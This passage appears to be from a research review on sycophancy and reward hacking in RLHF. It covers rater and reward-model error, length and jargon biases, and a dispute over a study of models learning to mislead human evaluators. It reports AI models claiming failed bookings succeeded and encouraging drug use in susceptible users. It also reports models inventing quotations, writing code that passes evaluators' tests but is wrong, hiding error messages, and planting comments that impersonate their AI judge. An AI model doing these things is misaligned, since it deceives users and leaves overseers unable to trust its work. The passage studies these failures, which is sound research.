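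After giving their ratings, participants in the third experiment learned that the researchers had assigned the model's stance in advance. Asking for new ratings at that point would have been a simple informed-rater test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

### Flattering only those who like it

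The GPT-4o update flattered almost everyone, so the failure was easy to notice. About five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on user feedback could also produce a more selective failure. The experiments used models that are small by today's standards, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and other language models played the users. The training method used individual answers, each rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

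One set of simulated users tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. This is rater error, because the users wanted a real booking and didn't know it had failed. Another set talked about temptations such as drug use and gave the model good ratings for encouraging them to give in. That is closer to rater preference, though some such users might later regret their ratings.

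The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second set reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could do this because the conversations contained clues about the user's character. Suppose encouragement gains one point with the susceptible 2% and loses one with the other 98%. Encouraging everyone would lose 0.96 points on average, so training would discourage it, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can still gain by encouraging only the 2%.

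A model normally has less opportunity to tailor a trick to a hired annotator than to a user. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick has to work on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal what they are like.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it mostly replaced lies about completed bookings with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. An average over all users, like those in OpenAI's A/B tests, could miss such a problem even if every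 rating were accurate.

The experiments show what a model can learn if some users give such ratings, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues thought it plausible that a small minority would. They didn't test this on people because repeatedly deploying models would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

### Would independent raters produce less sycophancy?

If users' stake in the answer is part of the problem, developers could have someone else rate the same answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that "author-coupled" labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters.

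Their argument relies on what they call self-agreement, the tendency to favour answers that match one's own beliefs. A user who sincerely states a misconception believes it, but only some independent raters will. Suppose people who believe the misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and others choose it 20% of the time. If a fifth of independent raters share the misconception, they will choose the agreeing answer in $0.2\times70\%+0.8\times20\%=30\%$ of comparisons, while users will choose it in 70%. If the reward model matches these choices exactly, the reward tilt is −0.85 with independent raters, which would train the model to be less sycophantic, and +0.85 with users, which would train it to be more so.

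Self-agreement of this kind is rater error, and a convincing fact-check should reduce it. But Shapira and colleagues mention another possible reason for sycophantic labels: raters may favour supportive answers even when they don't share the user's belief. If that is the main reason, independent raters might reward sycophancy nearly as much as raters who wrote the prompts do. Those who wrote the prompts could also favour flattery because it is aimed at them, which neither explanation covers.

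Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A good experiment would use prompts from people who hold the false beliefs they state. Three groups would judge the same pairs of agreeing and correcting answers: the prompt writers, strangers who share the belief, and strangers who don't. An earlier survey could establish who believes what. The difference in how often the two groups of strangers chose the agreeing answer would measure self-agreement. If the prompt writers chose it more often than strangers with the same belief, the likely cause would be their personal stake. Giving half of each group a fact-check would show how much of either difference was due to ignorance.

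Because the conjecture is about trained models, the researchers would also need to train a reward model on each group's labels, using the same number from each group, and then train a policy on each reward model. They would test the policies on new prompts containing false beliefs.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used part of this design to study whether people prefer models that write as they do. Users rated their own conversations with a model, and three outsiders then rated the same conversations as if they had been the users. The study did not examine sycophancy, but the same arrangement would work for false beliefs.

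Existing preference data offer only limited evidence on whether raters judge answers differently when they are the users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three public datasets and finds that the preferred answers are only modestly more agreeable overall. Raters often rewarded validation in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between models' answers, and in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of users. In the third dataset, Community Alignment, they often penalised it. This is evidence against a general preference for agreement. It is weaker evidence on whether raters' preferences depend on having made the claims themselves, because the datasets also differ in what users claim and how often those claims are valid.

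## Does the reward model learn what the labels say?

A reward model could give flattery high scores even if the raters whose choices it was trained on never favoured flattery. To check for this kind of error, researchers measure how much a feature of an answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user, raises the chance that raters choose the answer, and how much the same feature raises the reward model's score. If the two effects are about equal, the reward model has reproduced the raters' preference and any fault lies in the labels. A much larger or smaller effect in the reward model points to reward-model error.

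Ideally, people and the reward model judge the same pairs, because a feature that decides one set of comparisons may hardly matter in another.

### What the labels reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which here amounts to a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features:

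$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more, and $0$ if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ matters when the other listed features are equal.

The regression predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time on pairs it was not trained on. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time. Having more of any single feature moved an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

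The similar accuracies don't show that the reward model relies on the same 23 features. Both methods get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, and they may be wrong on different pairs.

It is also hard to estimate the separate effects of features that tend to occur together. The list had two measures of agreement, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied, and their effects were so hard to separate that the researchers reported only the combined figure. They also refitted the regression with a sixth of the data or one feature left out. Agreement stayed near the top of the ranking, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. These checks can't rule out an effect from some other feature that wasn't on the list.

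The regression also doesn't show why raters chose as they did. The question GPT-4 answered about agreement covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as agreement, though it isn't sycophancy. When an answer endorsed a false belief, the rater may have liked the endorsement or may have shared the belief.

Newer audits extract features from the data instead of starting with a list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few of 32 recurring features. A language model named the features from example pairs, and a regression estimated how each feature affected raters' choices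 between answers of equal length.

Across seven datasets, these features captured an average of about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could reflect real quality or a bias that the method missed. The audit provides little evidence about factual errors because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment marked such answers down. Developers often mix such datasets, which can leave a reward model without a consistent preference to learn.

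In one case, the reward model learned what the labels said, and Movva and colleagues showed that the fault lay in the labels. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31 points, often because voters chose an unsafe answer instead. A reward model trained on those votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed 1,000 of the labels, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%.

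Labels may also depend on things other than the features of the answers, such as how the rater was feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from distressing material, come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence that this happens to preference raters, so their numbers are only illustrative. If strain affected a fifth of the labels and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's overall win rate would rise from 50% to 53%, and the reward model would learn to score it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias. With $\beta=0.1$, the difference in score would more than triple the odds that the trained policy gives the validating answer.

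Fatigue or distress may change raters' choices, and checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't reveal this if they all worked under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for choices that drift over a session or after a run of distressing prompts. A reward model trained on such labels could match them perfectly and still fail to predict what the same raters would choose when rested.

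### Scoring the misconceptions

In the misconception test, the Claude 2 reward model scored agreeing answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. Much of this gap may reflect a reward for explanation rather than agreement, because bare corrections lack explanation and detail, and corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answers.

The agreeing answers also had an advantage, because Sharma and colleagues had selected them for high scores from another Anthropic reward model and had not done the same for the corrections. If the two reward models shared faults, this selection would have favoured agreeing answers that scored well because of those faults.

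Comparing these scores with human choices doesn't show whether the reward model learned the human labels correctly. The crowdworkers judged only the explained corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. The reward model was also trained partly on AI judgments about harmlessness, so even a clear gap between it and the crowdworkers might not come from errors in learning the human labels.

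In a further experiment, the researchers added an exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. This suggests that the model could already distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but gave truthfulness too little weight by default. The low weight could be a reward-model error, or it could accurately reflect the preferences of raters who often cared more about other things.

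### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to edit one feature of an answer, then have people and reward models choose between the two versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For length, they asked GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, then to shorten the result. They compared the two rewritten versions because rewriting tends to change other things too, and the original answer would not have had those side effects.

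Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores of four open reward models. People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also overrated vague answers, although three of the researchers served as the human judges for that feature. For lists, the reward models' scores roughly matched people's strong preference.

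For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. This is some evidence against the view that sycophancy comes from reward models exaggerating what raters like. However, the test covered only mild sycophancy. The users stated opinions, such as "modern art is lazy", and the researchers instructed GPT-4o to validate the user without going over the top. Nobody had to choose between an agreeable answer and a factually correct one. The researchers also asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs, and these chose the agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaced human raters with such models could end up with labels that favour sycophancy more.

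Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. On the sycophancy pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 40.6% of the time. Some of this was probably noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that implies all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs, even after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would agree 25% of the time, although these judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The majority vote on any one pair is therefore weak evidence, but the average over a hundred pairs is more reliable.

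The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, which is closer to the labels' rate than to the 20.9% for people. Perhaps experts' answers contain more jargon, and the training raters were rewarding the expertise. The edits added jargon without expertise, and the reward models still chose it far more often than people did. Length is harder to explain this way, because its relationship to people's choices was much the same in the training sample and the edited pairs. The labels apparently did little to teach the reward models to favour long answers. But the people who judged the edited pairs had not produced the training labels, so differences in taste may account for part of the gap for either feature.

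To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and rewrote the losing answer to include it. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, which taught the models to give lower scores to answers with the feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Reward models' original preference, compared with people's | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
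|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Much stronger | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | Much stronger | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | Much stronger | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly weaker | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| List formatting | About equal | −10.0 | +4.7 |

The changes in disagreement are distinguishable from chance only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models came closer to people's average preference but did not clearly get better at predicting which long answers people would like. Penalising a feature corrects reward-model error only if the reward model favours that feature more than the raters do. The reward models did not favour sycophancy or lists more than people did, so the same treatment pushed them away from people's preferences.

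### Length bias in more detail

It is difficult to change an answer's length without changing its content. In one of the paper's examples, the longer version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a daily duration and the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that scored the longer version higher might have been rewarding the extra information rather than its length.

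Mathematics allows a tighter test of length bias, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models three answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems: a correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

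The oldest of the five reward models, from 2023, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, so it was evidently rewarding the padding. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

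These results don't contradict those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested other reward models on everyday questions. The direction of the bias can depend on the test, even for a single reward model. One of the models that gave padded mathematics answers lower scores still gave longer answers higher scores on average in a broad benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. That correlation doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may often be better on that benchmark.

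The mathematics test compares reward models' choices with the correct answer, not with human choices. It shows that the models make mistakes, but raters might have made the same ones if they lost patience with a 477-word solution to a simple problem. We would need raters' judgments of the same three answers before calling the mistakes reward-model error.

Fein and colleagues also measured how much harm length bias did. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that best separated padded answers from concise ones, and subtracted it before the reward model computed a score. When a language model wrote 64 answers to each problem, the subtraction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point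 among answers the model ordinarily writes. The same technique did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other problems.

### Errors that held-out labels miss

Developers usually check a reward model on labels they kept out of training, but those labels come from the same kinds of pairs as the training labels. Suppose raters always choose the answer with more correct information, and that answer is also the longer one in every pair. A reward model that counts words and one that counts correct facts would both match every held-out label. They would disagree only when the longer answer has less correct information. The data contains no such pairs, but a policy might learn to write long answers with little information in them.

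Real datasets lack some of the comparisons needed to show what raters prefer. If both answers to every prompt correct the user's mistake, the labels can't show whether raters would have preferred an answer that agreed with the user. If the policy produces such an answer during training, the reward model will score it based on whatever it learned from other comparisons.

Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment. Judging from the examples, sustainability seems to have been irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since most of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn from these labels to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user wants to know about it. The researchers raise this risk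 but did not test whether it occurs.

They saw a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Those raters may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise any admission of doubt. Fein and colleagues found this fault in the reward models they tested. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. These models had different training data, so the result doesn't show that HH-RLHF caused the problem.

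What a reward model learns seems to depend on the language model it starts from as well as on the labels. Three reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues shared a training pipeline but started from different language models. The researchers kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The three models favored the user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Size may help explain the 43%, which came from a much smaller model, but not the difference between the other two, which were the same size. The comparison is inexact because each model was tested on a somewhat different set of questions.

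Accuracy on held-out labels also doesn't depend on how far apart two scores are. If one reward model puts the agreeing answer one point ahead and another puts it five points ahead, both predict the same winner. With $\beta=1$, training with the first multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 3, and training with the second multiplies them by about 150.

Attempts to fix a bias can go wrong for the same reasons. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

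According to the researchers, the policy could no longer earn reward through longer answers, so it shifted to more confident ones, which the reward model also scored highly. A simpler reason may also be that caveats take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief may drop them first. In either case, the fix would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the length of the answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers is enough to determine whether a fix removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or overcorrected, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The trained policy writes new answers, and the fixed set does not show how the reward model scores those. To find out, developers have to optimize a policy against the corrected reward model and measure several features of what it writes, along with its accuracy.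 The researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone and that no other had replaced it.

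## Did feedback training teach models to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what a flawed reward does to a policy by training models and having people judge their answers. The paper reported that RLHF made the models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right but hardly improved the answers themselves. A second team later examined the code and argued that much of the effect probably came from faults in the training setup. The two teams mostly agree on how the models were trained but disagree about whether that training resembles ordinary RLHF.

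### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with checkable answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 3,700 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

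The researchers started with a small SFT model for each task and trained it with reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for that task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

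Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. The freelancers could see the passage but had only three minutes, and reading it all at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
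|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of answers that evaluators called correct. The share that were correct barely changed. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators called correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise the rate might have changed just because the two versions failed on different questions.

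The paper's headline increases, 24.1% for reading (with the task-specific reward model) and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, each rate rose by about 60%. Each rate seems to be based on roughly 100 wrong answers per model, which gives the increases a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That margin is wide, but all three increases are larger than it.

In the experiment with the task-specific reward model, evaluators also became worse at recognising correct answers. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, about 11 points of the extra errors were wrong answers that they accepted, and about 5 were correct answers that they rejected or felt unsure about. By the same arithmetic, essentially all the extra errors in the other two experiments came from accepting wrong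 answers.

The trained models misled evaluators in different ways on different tasks. For a question about open-access journals, the model invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because of them. On one programming problem, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests.

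Rater preference probably doesn't explain these misjudgements. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had no reason to approve an answer just because they enjoyed the argument. They also don't seem to have tried less hard when judging the model after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes for both versions.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone does not make models as misleading, and that the flaws in the reward contribute.

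### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in 2026. They set out to build on the original work and first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The SFT model that came with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

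The code cut the stories off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story.

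The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model had no text to check the guess against. An argument could still earn a higher reward by sounding better. With two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the original model's accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. So the finding that RLHF didn't improve correctness is weak evidence about RLHF, because the model had little chance to improve.

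The control complicates this explanation somewhat. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the policy became more accurate, even though it may have seen the same shortened stories. If so, it may have learned from the minority of stories that contained the answer, or from clues in the wording of the options.

Chandna and colleagues call the missing text a bug and object that Wen and colleagues never mention it in their paper. Wen and colleagues did include an appendix table of the training inputs, which doesn't list the passage, but they didn't explain the omission or say that the code shortened the stories. A reader who knew that evaluators had the passage could easily assume that the models had it too.

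### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2, the original model, could not handle such long inputs, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and then justified its answer. Their new prompts described a check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would make invented quotations less useful.

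In a third run they kept the new model and prompts but took the stories away again.

| Run | Policy model | Story given to policy | Story given to reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | Opening only | None | About 52% → 50% |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1 | Whole | Whole | 49% → 72% |
| Stories removed again | Llama 3.1 | Opening only | None | Stayed near chance |

The last two runs differ only in the stories, so the stories explain most of the gain in accuracy. With enough information, training against this reward model taught the policy to answer correctly much more often.

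The cause of the misleading behaviour is less clear. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the third run, before they restored the stories. Either the new model or the new prompts must have caused the change, but the researchers didn't test the two separately. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

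However, the definition doesn't capture Wen and colleagues' main concern. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% can still learn to defend its guesses more persuasively, and only human evaluators can show whether it has. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the models in the second and third runs misled people more or less than before training.

They also did not repeat two of the three original experiments. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it never saw the stories either. In the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun the training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. Each run of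 the reading experiment had used eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and their budget was small.

### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who have limited time and can't check a long document for every answer. They defended the shortened stories by saying that common training software truncates inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

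That last point is fair. The rewards came from ordinary preference data or simple tests, and the policy found the misleading arguments by itself. But a reward model that cannot check the facts will reward persuasive falsehoods as much as persuasive truths, whatever its designers intended. The paper contrasts its "standard RLHF pipeline" with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be exploited, and the missing stories weaken that contrast.

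The comparison with hurried raters is also inexact. Three minutes is enough to look up a quotation in a passage or search for a name. Before RLHF, the freelancers judged 57% to 59% of the reading answers correctly, which is poor but better than guessing, though some of that advantage may have come from noticing incoherent arguments. The people whose labels trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the full stories either, but according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reward model was trained on their verdicts without the information they had relied on.

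### Raters who see only part of what happened

The idea behind the reply, that raters with incomplete information teach models to mislead, has a firmer basis in theory. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater considers which events $s'$ could lie behind this evidence, gives each a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$, and judges by the average:

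$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

If raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to an additive constant. The policy then learns to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent can install software normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or not try, and the rater reads a log. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not errors are suppressed, so only failures matter here. Suppose not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, which is lower because people dislike having errors hidden from them.

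When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure, the silent log's expected score is $-6p$. Hiding a failure scores higher than showing it whenever $-6p>-5$, or $p<5/6$. Even a fairly suspicious rater, who thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not, scores the silent log at −3 and the honest one at −5, and so rewards the agent for hiding the error. If $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, which is 1 here, the general threshold is $p<5/(5+r)$.

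A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. If $p=0.9$, the silent log scores −5.4, worse than a visible failure. An agent that knows the installation will almost certainly fail should not attempt it, but it will earn more by trying and failing visibly. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is. Hiding the failure is an example of what they call deceptive inflation, where the rater overestimates the result and the policy gains from it, and neither behavior requires intent on the model's part.

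They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the former must show at least one of these two failures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the idea as an inequality. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value and $\Delta=J_{\text{obs}}-J$ the evaluators' error. If $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the policy that looks best and $\pi^*$ the one that is best, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})\geq J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$, which rearranges to

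$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\Delta(\pi^*)\;\geq\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}}).$$

A worse policy can look best only if the evaluators' error favours it by at least the gap in true value. When $p=0.5$, hiding a failed installation lowers the policy's true value by 1 but makes the rater overestimate it by 3, so the policy appears 2 better. Li and colleagues apply this to agents whose evaluators check only the final result.

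In principle, developers could correct for what raters can't see if they knew what the raters believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. But the feedback sometimes lacks the necessary information. For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from raters' choices how much they would mind the suppression. Real raters also don't form beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler model, in which a rater's belief consists of how strongly the behaviour seems to show certain features.

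### What the dispute leaves open

The theory considers rater error alone, assuming that the policy sees the whole situation and that the reward model learns the raters' judgements exactly. The reading experiment met neither condition, because the policy rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly and the reward models had less information than a person with the passage.

Much of the reading result therefore points to reward-model error, as defined here. A rater with the story could catch at least some of the invented quotations that a reward model without it could not. More careful labels would not have helped much, because the reward model still couldn't have checked an answer against the story. The repaired run is consistent with this diagnosis, but Chandna and colleagues gave the stories to the policy and the reward model at the same time. Giving the full story to only one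 of them would show which omission mattered more.

The programming result is better evidence that a model can learn to exploit rater error. The reward copied a shortcut that people take, which is to run a few simple tests and trust the outcome. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves and that weren't used in training. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant ($p=0.049$). But the researchers wrote this reward by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model trained on people's ratings would have learned the same shortcut.

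In both tasks, the human study shows that people made more mistakes when judging the trained models' answers. It doesn't show that these mistakes caused the training to go wrong, because the evaluators' verdicts were never used for training. To test that, researchers could collect labels from raters who have three minutes with each story, then use them to train a reward model that is given the full story. They would then train a policy that is also given the full story, and have new people judge its answers, half with three minutes and half with no time limit. If the evaluators with three minutes accepted wrong answers more often than before training, but those with no limit didn't, rater error would be the likely cause.

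Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can teach models to mislead, and that this has happened with feedback from users, which Carroll had studied earlier with Williams. But they question whether this experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

Giving the judge all the evidence may not be enough either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, yet its scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, these comments appeared in almost every solution. A human rater would probably not be fooled by that trick, so the result is stronger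 evidence about AI judges than about people.

Accuracy in that experiment rose to about 73% before it declined, so a shorter run would have looked like a success. Chandna and colleagues stopped their repaired run after 536 training steps, when accuracy was near its highest point, and did not test whether accuracy would have declined with further training.

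## How is reward-model overoptimization recognised?

With overoptimization, the quality of answers rises and then falls. This is easy to see when answers can be checked, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But most prompts have no answer key, and paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training would be very expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a model in place of the raters.

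### The gold-reward experiment

OpenAI researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept a tenth of the 100,000 labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

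The small reward models were trained only on which answer won, as they would be with human raters. Gold scores are easy to obtain, so the researchers could measure best-of-n up to $n=60{,}000$.

They used KL divergence to measure how far each run had gone. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives it. Rank all the answers the policy might write by their reward, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

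$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is called a nat. Best-of-4 comes to about 0.6 nats and best-of-1,000 to 5.9.

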